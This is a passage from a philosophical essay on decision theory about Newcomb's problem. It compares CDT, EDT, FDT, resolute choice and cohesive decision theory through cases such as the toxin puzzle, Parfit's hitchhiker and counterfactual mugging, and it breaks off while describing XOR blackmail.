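Eve can solve her problem without binding herself if she follows EDT. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine replacing her with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. If the advisers are alike, one adviser's refusal is evidence that the others are refusing too. An evidential decision theorist would treat that as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not.

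Being able to control its later acts is not always an advantage for an agent, even one that follows CDT. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example of Arif Ahmed's in which the open box is empty and the closed box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting on the predictor wins $25 or loses $75, and betting against it wins $75 or loses $25. An agent that makes these decisions one at a time knows that it will later bet on the predictor. If it expects the closed box to be full, it expects $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking both, so it takes one.

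Now suppose the agent can settle both decisions at once, after the prediction. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would pay $175 if the closed box is full. But if the agent leans towards that plan, the predictor has probably foreseen two-boxing, so taking one box and betting against the predictor would be better. If the agent leans towards one box, taking both looks better again. In one version of the example, Schwarz finds that CDT leaves the agent undecided, with an expected payoff of $75. Under the form of CDT he prefers, an agent without the extra control expects $125. Binding helps in Newcomb's problem because it can influence the prediction, which control gained afterwards can't do.

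### Is being unable to bind an excuse?

Meacham formulates the attitude of Arntzenius and colleagues as the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The Binding Principle can excuse EDT as well as CDT. In an example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. An agent following EDT then bets on the Red Sox every time, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. Over the ten games, this agent has an expected loss of $7. An agent following CDT ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees,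 for an expected gain of $7. If the agent following EDT could bind itself before hearing any announcements, it would also bet on the Yankees, so the principle excuses EDT.

The principle helps CDT less in Newcomb's problem. Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can influence this forecast, so even a CDT agent that can bind itself to any choice takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

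Meacham rejects the principle anyway. Giving an agent the option of binding itself changes the decision problem, so saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself only means that she would be fine in a different situation. He concedes that if no theory could avoid the bad result without binding, the result would not be a fault in any particular theory. But some theories can avoid it, including one he constructs, called cohesive decision theory.

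A strategy, in this theory, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, including every set of beliefs it might have by then. The value of a strategy s is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : s) is the agent's *initial* credence in w on the supposition that it follows s, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. When it has to choose, the agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. In other words, it does what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to. It needs no willpower and no earlier plan, unlike the agents in the theories of resolute choice that David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend. Cohesive decision theory is a form of updateless choice, and under it the later act is a real choice and a rational one.

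The agent's evidence still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. But the theory has to specify which initial credences to use. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences the agent had, and prefers those the agent ought to have with no evidence. People disagree a good deal about what those would be, especially for something as odd as a near-perfect predictor.

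Acting as if bound can also go wrong when the agent isn't bound. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. If she could have bound herself to that strategy, the binding would also have kept her from drinking. Without it, she follows the theory by going to the bar, but nothing stops her from drinking there.

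Cohesive decision theory comes in causal and evidential versions. In the causal version, the agent does what it would have committed itself to doing earlier for causal reasons. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, no commitment could have influenced it, so the agent would have had no causal reason to commit to taking one box and still takes both. The timing of the prediction therefore still matters if the theory counts only effects, even when the agent never actually made a commitment.

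### Committed all along?

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to show that causal decision theorists should take one box even in the standard problem. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. He argues by distinguishing the decision, a state of mind in which beliefs and desires settle into an intention, from the act that follows it.

He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device reads their intention at midnight, and the payment doesn't depend on whether they drink. But they will have no reason to drink at noon, and anyone who foresees this seems unable to form the intention.

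On Spohn's account, a real decision made before midnight causes both the reading on the device and the drinking at noon. The agent weighs these effects together, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, so CDT favours deciding to drink. Being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so the next day the agent empties the glass "without wasting any further thought".

In the same way, the decision to take one box could cause both the forecast and the act. Ellery Eells had earlier proposed that the common cause is something in the agent's past that influences both the forecast and the decision. The tickle defence then applies, and an agent that knows what it has decided takes both boxes. For Spohn, the predictor detects the decision itself. He illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, someone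 with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

This works well for an agent that decides before the prediction, but in the standard problem the agent hears about the boxes only after the prediction. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and that deliberating may only reveal this commitment. People believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having considered the question, and a decision could be settled in advance in the same way. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but sees no such weakness in his treatment of the toxin puzzle.

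The weakness is serious. Someone's other beliefs about polar bears settle what they would say about Africa, but it is less clear what settles the choice of boxes. Spohn says that the agent is committed to one box by being rational. This assumes that reason favours one box, which two-boxers deny. In the same sense, an agent that has always reasoned by ordinary CDT has been committed all along to taking both.

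If the agent decided before the prediction, the later act is somewhere between a choice and a mechanical process. The act carries out a decision that was rational when the agent made it. The agent is physically able to take the second box but doesn't reconsider whether to.

### Binding in advance of any known problem

An agent that has never heard of the boxes could bind itself to take one box if it ever meets such a predictor. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and counts Spohn among its supporters. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* has a similar proposal for an AI that can easily precommit by rewriting its own code. If the AI doesn't know what form the problem will take, it would have to give itself a disposition that generally does well on such problems.

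The usual argument for pre-emptive binding is that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem and no worse elsewhere. Schwarz disputes the second half with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There are again two boxes, and the open one holds $1,000. A demon has worked out what the agent would do in the *ordinary* Newcomb's problem. She has put a million in the closed box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it would take only one. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, including people who take one box in the ordinary problem, because she has not based the prize on what they do with hers. With infallible predictors, the payoffs are:

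| | Ordinary problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Bound to take one box in the ordinary problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Would take both boxes in the ordinary problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Binding gains $999,000 in the ordinary problem and loses $1,000,000 in Newcomb's Revenge. If a is the agent's credence that it will face the ordinary problem and r its credence that it will face the demon, binding pays when

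a × $999,000 > r × $1,000,000

so a must be about 0.1% larger than r. An agent sure to meet exactly one of them should bind itself only if its credence in the ordinary problem is above 50.025%. Wording the commitment more carefully doesn't help, because any commitment to one-boxing in the ordinary problem is precisely what the demon penalises.

Newcomb's Revenge is fair by Arbital's standard, which requires that the payoffs depend only on how the agent is disposed to behave, in any situation, and not on the reasoning behind that behaviour. The demon cares only about what the agent would do with the ordinary boxes. Rather than call the demon unfair, defenders of FDT could better reply that FDT evaluates whole policies, so an agent that thought the demon more common could follow FDT and take both boxes in the ordinary problem. But a defender who says this concedes Schwarz's point that the best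 disposition depends on which predictors are around.

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that ordinary life rewards trustworthiness all the time, while vengeful demons are rare. The reader was drawing on Soares (2014). *Newcomblike problems are the norm* argues that people constantly reveal how they will act through their faces, posture and habits, and that others respond to these signs. In its example, a candidate interviews for a job worth $100,000. A candidate with a confident manner gets the job whether they then act boldly or timidly. A shy candidate doesn't get it either way, and if they act boldly they are also laughed at, which is as bad as losing $10. Once the interview has begun, acting timidly is never worse and sometimes better, so CDT favours it. But candidates who know they will be timid come across as shy and don't get the job. A CDT agent that thought about this early enough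 would precommit to being bold.

If such situations are ten times as common as their opposites, and the stakes are those in the table, ten ordinary encounters and one with the demon leave the bound agent $8,990,000 ahead. Schwarz replied that real people care about integrity, their reputation and the other person's welfare as well as money, so keeping faith may already be the best act given what they value, with no need for a commitment or a new decision theory. Soares himself notes that a sense of honour changes the payoffs in this way.

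The reply from everyday life is nonetheless good evidence that being trustworthy is beneficial. It supports a disposition to one-box less directly, because someone can be honest with employers and still take both boxes from an alien. For some jobs, such as buying companies cheaply, an employer might also prefer someone who always takes all the money available. Predictors who reward restraint are probably more common than those who punish it, and since the required margin is only 0.1%, that may be enough. But this is a judgement about the world that doesn't follow from any decision theory.

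### A scan on Monday and a scan on Wednesday

Suppose that on Tuesday a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite its own decision procedure. One predictor scanned it on Monday, and another will scan it on Wednesday. On Thursday each predictor presents its own pair of boxes.

On Tuesday, the agent decides what its new procedure should do with each pair of boxes. It adopts a rule to take only one of the Wednesday predictor's boxes, because that rule will cause the predictor to put in the million. The same rule for the Monday predictor's boxes would cost the agent $1,000 and couldn't affect a scan that has already happened. So the agent adds an exception to take both boxes if the prediction came from a scan before Tuesday.

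If the Monday predictor was good enough to foresee the rewriting, it also foresaw the exception and left its closed box empty. Both predictors could then know equally well what the agent will do on Thursday, yet the agent gets $1,000 from the Monday predictor and $1,000,000 from the other. An agent that predictably took one box from each would have got $2,000,000 in all.

Defenders of FDT call the rewritten procedure Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any further agents it creates keep the same dividing date, so the date would still be Tuesday after another rewriting on Friday. In the dilemma where twins choose whether to cooperate, the agent cooperates with a copy made on Wednesday but defects against one made on Monday, even if the Monday copy also rewrote itself on Tuesday and now runs an identical procedure.

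Arbital treats this as a serious fault in CDT, because a rational agent would decide one way and want its later self to decide another. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an agent should treat its future acts like those of another agent. A causal decision theorist can reply along these lines that CDT's recommendations differ because on Tuesday the agent can still influence the Wednesday scan, but on Thursday it can't. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives the agent no way to earn the Monday predictor's million. A causal decision theorist has to say that by Tuesday the agent could no longer do anything to get that money.

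### What the agent must believe beforehand

The decision to bind oneself also depends on odd beliefs, so requiring a precommitment does not keep them out of rational choice. The agent needs some credence that a predictor will come, that it will examine the agent after the binding and detect it, and that it will reward one-boxing and not the reverse. Suppose binding takes $10 worth of trouble and the only possible predictor is the standard infallible one. Binding is then worthwhile if the agent's credence in meeting this predictor is above about 1 in 100,000. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 million values the binding at ten cents and sensibly does nothing. Someone more credulous binds themselves, and gives up $1,000 if the predictor turns out to be a fraud.

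The earlier belief will often have less support than the later one. Someone standing in front of the boxes may have watched the predictor succeed a thousand times, but someone deciding whether to bind themselves in case such a predictor ever appears usually has only a general opinion about what sorts of predictors exist.

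## Is a predictable decision already a commitment?

Many one-boxers think that an agent standing in front of the boxes needs no earlier commitment, because a good predictor can foresee a decision before anyone has made it. Their argument has five steps:

1. The predictor fills the closed box if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone, and on no other condition.
2. So an earlier commitment brings in the million only by making it foreseeable that the agent will take one box.
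3. The predictor can foresee a decision on the spot just as well.
4. So an agent that decides on the spot to take one box will almost certainly find the million there, as a committed agent would.
5. So deciding on the spot is as good as having committed.

Some one-boxers add that the agent is already committed to taking one box, or at least to a way of making decisions that leads to that choice.

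Given the usual predictor, the first four steps are hard to fault. Step 3 would fail for a predictor that only read people's diaries, since a diary may contain a resolution but not a decision its owner hasn't thought about yet. Step 5 is ambiguous. It could mean that deciding on the spot is rewarded as well as having committed, which two-boxers accept, or that the agent has as good a reason to do it, which doesn't follow. Even CDT favours committing before the prediction, because the commitment helps to cause the prediction, and a decision made at the table comes too late to do that. A decision can also be predictable before the agent has made it, just as astronomers can know the date of a solar eclipse before it happens.

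Two-boxers sometimes compare the problem to an unfair race in which the organisers secretly plan to give the prize to the heaviest runner. An athlete who learned of the plan early enough could gain weight beforehand, but one who didn't can only run as well as possible on the day, and losing the prize to a heavier runner doesn't mean that athlete ran badly. One-boxers can reply that nobody can gain fifty kilos at the starting line, whereas anyone standing in front of the boxes can still take just one.

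### The argument from success

Yudkowsky turns this difference into the principle that a rational person never ends up "envying someone else's mere choices". Chappell quotes and disputes this principle in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. In the example, Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while Irene takes one and gets $1,000,000. Yudkowsky thinks that Rachel envies Irene only her choice, which Rachel could have made herself. Chappell replies that Rachel doesn't envy the choice, but would like to have had Irene's disposition when the predictor examined her and then taken both boxes anyway, leaving with $1,001,000.

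One-boxers taunt people like Rachel with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis answers for the two-boxers that they "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the closed box was already empty when they chose. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that irrationality will pay well if a good enough predictor rewards it. Lewis prefers to say "pre-rewarded", because the irrational act doesn't cause the reward.

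Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must accept this moral too, and concludes with regret that they needn't. He imagines that the predictor instead fills the closed box whenever it foresees the choice that is irrational under EDT. Let x be the agent's credence that the closed box is full if it takes one box, and y its credence that the box is full if it takes both. If x is greater than y + 0.001, taking both is irrational under EDT, so the predictor rewards taking both. An agent that knows this must have x near 0 and y near 1, which contradicts the assumption. If x is less than y + 0.001, taking one box is irrational under EDT, so x must be near 1 and y near 0, again a contradiction. If x equals y + 0.001, neither choice is irrational under EDT and the predictor never fills the box, so the agent has no reason to have x above y.

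An agent that follows CDT can expect in advance that the predictor will reward the choice CDT rejects. An agent that follows EDT can't expect this of the choice EDT rejects, though it may still lose out by surprise. Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently think that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing and one-boxers can consistently think that they prove a lot. *Richness and rationality* defends the same conclusion.

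*Two-boxing is irrational* tries to settle the dispute using only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. Suppose someone has decided to take both boxes but hasn't yet picked them up. Their aim can't be to get the most money, because they have thought all along that they will get more if they take one box. It can't be to get at least $1,000 either, because taking one box would very probably achieve that too. They can only say that they will get more than they *would* if they took one box. According to the essay, an aim of this kind justifies an act only if it leads to a plain aim, stated without a "would". For example, a negotiator who wants to make more than a rival would have made, and believes the rival would have made $1 million, has the plain aim of making more than $1 million. That gives the negotiator a reason to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer has no plain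 aim that favours two boxes over one.

The reasoning is careful, but a two-boxer can reject the principle, which returns the debate to the same standoff. On the two-boxer's view, choosing means comparing what would happen if one took each option, and no further aim is necessary.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) makes a better case for the argument from success. Greene points out that the predictor rewards people for being predicted to one-box, whatever theory they follow, and not for irrationality as such. Two-boxers should therefore accept that, on their view, rational people will predictably end up worse off, and not blame this on a predictor that penalises rationality.

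Greene compares testing a decision theory to testing a drug. In an experiment on Newcomb's problem, we can vary either the act or the theory that the agent follows. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including what is in the closed box, everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. If we vary the theory, people whose theory favours one box mostly get $1,000,000 and the others mostly get $1,000. Greene thinks the second experiment can be the right test of rationality, because it would be odd if someone's rationality still left them worse off once we had allowed for differences in luck, ability and accuracy of belief. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer reply that the sign of rationality is how much wealth someone's choices create in the long run, not how much they have. Two-boxing does well by that measure, because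 it adds $1,000 to whatever is in the closed box.

The experiment has to be fair. Greene says that if a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, their deaths would be no evidence against CDT, just as a flu drug isn't ineffective because someone poisoned all the patients who took it. The experiment also doesn't support every act that would be good news. Changing one's decision theory wouldn't remove a gene like the one in Spohn's smoking example, so the experiment gives no reason to stop smoking in that case.

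The causal form of the experiment begins when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, as in Meacham's example, Greene says that we would be testing whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. This is a large concession, because although Greene's argument doesn't require a commitment to one box in particular, it still requires that the agent could have adopted its way of deciding before the prediction.

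*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, shows why we should be wary of judging a theory by how embarrassing its results look. Professor Causey works in a building where each electrical outlet scans people's brains as they approach. If the outlet predicts a touch, it shocks anyone who touches it and gives a worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody if touched and otherwise does nothing. Touching is better either way, so Causey touches every outlet and always gets a shock. Children, cats and first-year students leave the outlets alone and are fine, and no one has ever heard the melody.

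The visitor then meets Professor Evidentia, who wants to give her a painful shock for her own good. Last week, a predictor gave the visitor twenty shocks if it foresaw that Evidentia would not shock her today, and none if it foresaw that she would. A shock today would therefore be strong evidence that the visitor was not shocked last week. But the visitor already remembers whether she was, so she begs Evidentia not to shock her.

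Causey looks foolish and Evidentia looks cruel, but their problems have the same structure. If Causey should keep his fingers to himself, Evidentia should fire the stun gun. Elga concludes that details of the stories mislead our intuitions in at least one of them, and that each side still has to explain why the wrong answer is tempting. Elga also notes a familiar reply on Causey's behalf, that he should have become someone who doesn't touch outlets. His failure to do so may show that he is irrational, but it is no objection to CDT, which would have recommended the change.

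### Sticking to a plan

Some two-boxers think a commitment is real only if it can't be broken. They conclude that anyone who still wonders what to do wasn't committed and should take both boxes. But people often keep resolutions that they could break. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that keeping a resolution can be rational even when breaking it would have better consequences.

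Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and a neighbour's a little later. Both would do better by harvesting together, but the neighbour will help first only if the farmer sincerely promises to help in return. The farmer is about to retire to Florida and has no feelings for the neighbour either way, so once the farmer's own crops are in, helping would only leave the farmer worse off. If the farmer always chooses the act with the best consequences, they know they won't help and can't sincerely promise to, so the two harvest separately.

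Gauthier's solution is to compare whole courses of action. The farmer would do best by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but nobody can choose that combination, because a sincere assurance includes the intention to keep it. The best course the farmer can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier thinks this gives the farmer a sufficient reason to help when the time comes. An objector, who Gauthier says might be Derek Parfit, thinks that claim is false but that the farmer would do well to believe it.

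Gauthier had earlier called an agent that reasons like this a constrained maximiser. As Greene states the general rule, the agent should now follow a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. Gauthier's rule can support either choice because it doesn't specify which earlier time. Before the prediction, the best plan was to take one box, but afterwards it was to take both.

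McClennen's theory of resolute choice fills this gap with the moment when the agent actually made its resolution. An agent that heard about the boxes beforehand and resolved to take one should then take one, although, unlike an agent that has bound itself, it could still take both. The value of the resolution depends on how likely the agent is to keep it. If the agent has an even chance of keeping it, and the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent finally does, the agent can expect $500,500, halfway between the usual figures for one-boxing and two-boxing.

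An agent that hears about the boxes only after the prediction never had the chance to make a resolution. Greene observes that resolute choice then favours taking both boxes, as CDT does. Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids this by having the agent do what it *would* have bound itself to do. But Greene finds a problem with the causal version, because an agent that sets aside all its evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. With a near-perfect predictor and the standard prizes, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the agent's initial credence that the prediction hasn't happened yet exceeds about 0.001, and nobody knows how to assign that credence. Greene suggests that FDT might do better here, because it doesn't depend on the order of events.

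Gauthier later made the rule stricter. An agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan. The farmer passes this test, because helping the neighbour is better than having harvested alone. Someone whose threat has failed does not, because carrying out the threat only adds to their losses. A resolution to take one box also passes if the agent made it early enough to influence the predictor.

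### The toxin puzzle

The toxin puzzle that Spohn discusses, with its payment for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day, comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). There a billionaire offers a million dollars, and the illness lasts a day. If the illness is as bad as losing $1,000, the payoffs are:

| | Intended at midnight to drink | Did not intend to drink |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks the toxin | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
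| Doesn't drink it | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Adding $1,000 to every entry gives the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with drinking in place of taking one box. But the person hears about the offer before midnight, so they do have time to commit themselves to drinking, and the puzzle is whether they can.

Kavka rules out the easy ways to win the money. The person's son suggests hiring a hitman to enforce the plan, but the contract forbids outside incentives and hypnosis. The person then looks for evidence that previous winners were the ones who drank. A private investigator reports that there were no previous winners or, in another version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. Drinking is therefore not evidence of having won, so EDT gives no reason to do it.

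That leaves sheer resolve, and Kavka doubts it is enough. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, and not a command that people can give themselves at will. The million dollars gives the person a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but they have no reason to drink it. Similarly, if someone offered you a million dollars to believe the moon is hollow, you would want to believe it, but you still wouldn't have any evidence for it.

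Gauthier and McClennen hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan has a reason to drink, and so can form the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on this. People who find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank see Gauthier's and McClennen's conclusion as a reason to reject their theories. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both solutions and examines the morals that Kavka draws.

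If Kavka is right, there is a problem for the first camp, which says that a rational agent takes one box only because of an earlier commitment. An agent that is sure it will have no good reason to take one box when the time comes can't sincerely intend to do so. It can bind itself if it has the means, but it can't simply decide to take one box unless it already thinks that one-boxing will be rational when it chooses, which is the second camp's view. Kavka mentions one exception, people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. They can form the intention because breaking the promise would mean losing something they care about, which changes the payoffs.

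### One commitment for every case

An agent might try to avoid preparing for each predictor separately. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied (2026) proposes that people commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the great commitment.

Suppose a blackmailer knows an embarrassing secret and wants $100 to keep quiet. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people who he predicts will pay. It would be good to have committed to refusing, so the great commitment requires refusing, even for someone who never thought about blackmail. Or suppose a driver finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and will take them to the city only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. At the cash machine, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying, but they pay because of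 the great commitment, which is also why the driver rescued them.

According to Schmied, people who make this commitment will act as FDT recommends, even when keeping it is fatal, but nobody has to call those acts rational. Decision theory studies which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" studies how we should "force our future selves to be irrational". Schmied thinks people can do this, much as someone can tell themselves in the evening to get up early and then do it despite not feeling like it.

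Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent that makes a grand commitment only becomes Son-of-CDT, which takes one box only when the prediction comes after the commitment. Schmied replied that hardly anyone has this problem, since nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That is plausible for real people, but the standard Newcomb's problem stipulates such a predictor. An agent that makes the grand commitment for causal reasons after the prediction still has no causal reason to take one box, so in this case it no longer matches FDT.

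It is also unclear how much the commitment requires. Schmied deliberately leaves its content open. When a reader worried about committing to something crazy, Schmied replied that people could then decide they hadn't meant anything like that. But a predictor could foresee this, and a blackmailer has no reason to leave someone alone if they will disown the commitment as soon as keeping it would hurt them.

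Wei Dai, who did early work on updateless choice, objected instead that the proposal gave up the argument over what "rational" means to make FDT's advice easier to accept, though Dai thought the meaning mattered more. Dai argued that we shouldn't concede that people ought to make their future selves irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account on which people should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answered that the proposal was mainly a way to talk to people who reject FDT, so that they could accept a smaller claim first and discuss the deeper disagreement afterwards. Schmied also suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that such a compromise would be hard to take back and would leave people more confused about rationality. Schmied doesn't favour the commitment framing either, and thinks that a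 full defence of FDT's advice can't avoid metaphysics.

The toxin puzzle suggests that Dai's complaint has practical consequences too. If the traveller, while still in the desert, believes that it will be irrational to pay, they may be unable to sincerely intend to pay, and the driver will leave them there. Schmied's solution is for people to come to value loyalty to their past selves. That could work, but it would give the traveller a reason to pay, so it would be odd to keep calling the payment irrational.

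### Where the dispute is only about words

Some of this disagreement is verbal. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's essay, said that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions. In his view, CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision procedure, and Newcomb's problem shows that a rational procedure can produce an irrational act. Greene's two experiments separate the same questions. A two-boxer and a one-boxer who both accept this distinction may disagree only about whether to call the act or the procedure "rational".

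The same goes for "commitment". Suppose an agent had never heard of the boxes before the prediction. It takes one box, as the predictor foresaw, and finds the million. One person says that the agent was committed all along and another says that it was merely predictable, but they agree about everything that happened.

They can still disagree about what the agent should do when it faces the boxes. The following table compares the choices each view supports when the agent hasn't bound itself. Throughout, the predictor is reliable and models the agent's reasoning, and the agent can't tell by introspection what was predicted.

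| View | Agent resolved to take one box before the prediction | Agent first heard of the boxes after the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| McClennen's resolute choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Gauthier's constrained maximisation | One box, judged from before the prediction | Depends on which earlier time counts |
| Schmied's great commitment | One box | One box, if the great commitment came before the prediction |
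| EDT and FDT | One box | One box |

The right-hand column describes the standard problem, which the meaning of "commitment" doesn't settle. Someone might follow CDT for years, first hear about the boxes after the prediction, and become convinced at the table that they should take only one. A good enough predictor would have foreseen the change of mind and put the million in. This person can't look to an earlier commitment for guidance, because they never made one. Even if Spohn is right that people can be committed without knowing it, this person can find out which choice they are committed to only by making up their mind.

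## What if the agent can already see what is in the boxes?

In a version of the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in the small box and $1,000,000 in the large one. The predictor filled the large box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and taking only the large one pays $1,000,000.

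If the agent can see what is in the boxes, CDT and EDT agree that it should take both. The agent can still believe that the predictor is right 99% of the time. That belief made EDT favour one box in the ordinary problem, but it makes no difference here because the agent already knows the prediction. If both boxes contain money and the agent takes both, it will conclude that the predictor has made a rare mistake.

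But a predictor that can follow this reasoning will usually leave the large box empty for an agent that follows CDT or EDT. If the predictor is 99% accurate, such an agent can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 beside a visible million can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, since in the other 1% of cases it finds the large box empty and takes the small one. A CDT or EDT agent that knew of the problem before the prediction would pay up to $979,010 to bind itself to do the same.

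EDT also recommends a stranger remedy, paying for a blindfold, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and forecasts the choice made under it, the agent is back in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and expects $990,000 from taking one box. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing contents it could have ignored. Once the prediction is made, a CDT agent would pay nothing for the blindfold, because it would take both boxes with or without it.

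Many of the one-boxers in Schwarz's undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also favoured leaving the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent. They were arguing from the benefits of being committed, which don't depend on whether the agent can see the money.

### The traveller in the city

Schmied's story of the traveller in the desert is a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a case due to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Yudkowsky and Soares give it numbers. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying about paying $1,000 on arrival, and dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once the traveller is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT both advise keeping the money. Before the driver decides, the expected values are:

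Would pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Would keep the money: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Adding $1,001,000 to each gives $990,010 and $11,000, the figures for the transparent boxes. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000.

Some philosophers would nonetheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust intuitions that vary so much with the framing. They suggest that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. If that is why people would pay, their intuition gives FDT little support, because gratitude is a reason to pay even a driver who never predicted anything.

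The two cases can also differ in timing. The hitchhiker hears the offer before the driver judges their honesty, so they can commit to paying, but someone who walks into a room with two transparent boxes may have had no chance to commit beforehand. A person who thinks one-boxing requires an earlier commitment can therefore tell the hitchhiker to commit in the desert and pay in the city, and still take both boxes if they had no chance to commit.

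Carlsmith asks why the traveller should need a commitment device. In the desert they would gladly rig up a bomb that blows off their arm unless they pay, so why not skip the bomb and just pay? In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni responds by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values their survival as much as they do, meets them in the city, and the frail and harmless driver demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni's point is that nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn the money.

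DiGiovanni relies on time-slice rationality, a view from the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, a person in the desert and the same person in the city are separate decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one, if they can. But merely intending that the later one will pay doesn't oblige the later one to pay, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

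People do keep resolutions to go to the gym and promises to keep a secret, but DiGiovanni replies that the effort already spent, or a guilty conscience, makes following through more attractive when the time comes. It is harder to imagine that an agent who sees two full boxes would feel worse about taking both.

The comparison with the mother leaves out the prediction, though. The driver's reason for rescuing her child was not a prediction that she would burn $5. If it had been, burning the money would look less silly, but her case would then be as puzzling as the traveller's.

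### Paying for a lost coin toss

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. The predictor explains the arrangement and asks for $100.

CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, because the agent knows that it will get nothing in return. Before the toss, however, an agent that pays could expect 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 with a perfect predictor, while one that refuses could expect $0. With a fallible predictor, an agent that pays still has the higher expected payoff if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. An agent that knew about the toss in advance would have wanted to bind itself to paying.

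Counterfactual mugging is harder for one-boxers than the transparent boxes. With transparent boxes, people who would leave the $1,000 mostly go home with a million. In counterfactual mugging, everyone who pays ends up $100 poorer than those who refused after the same toss. Payers do better on average only if we include people whose coin landed tails, and anyone the predictor asks for $100 knows that their coin did not land tails.

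### A letter about termites

So far CDT and EDT have agreed. They disagree about XOR blackmail, a case by Soares and Fallenstein that Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

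- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

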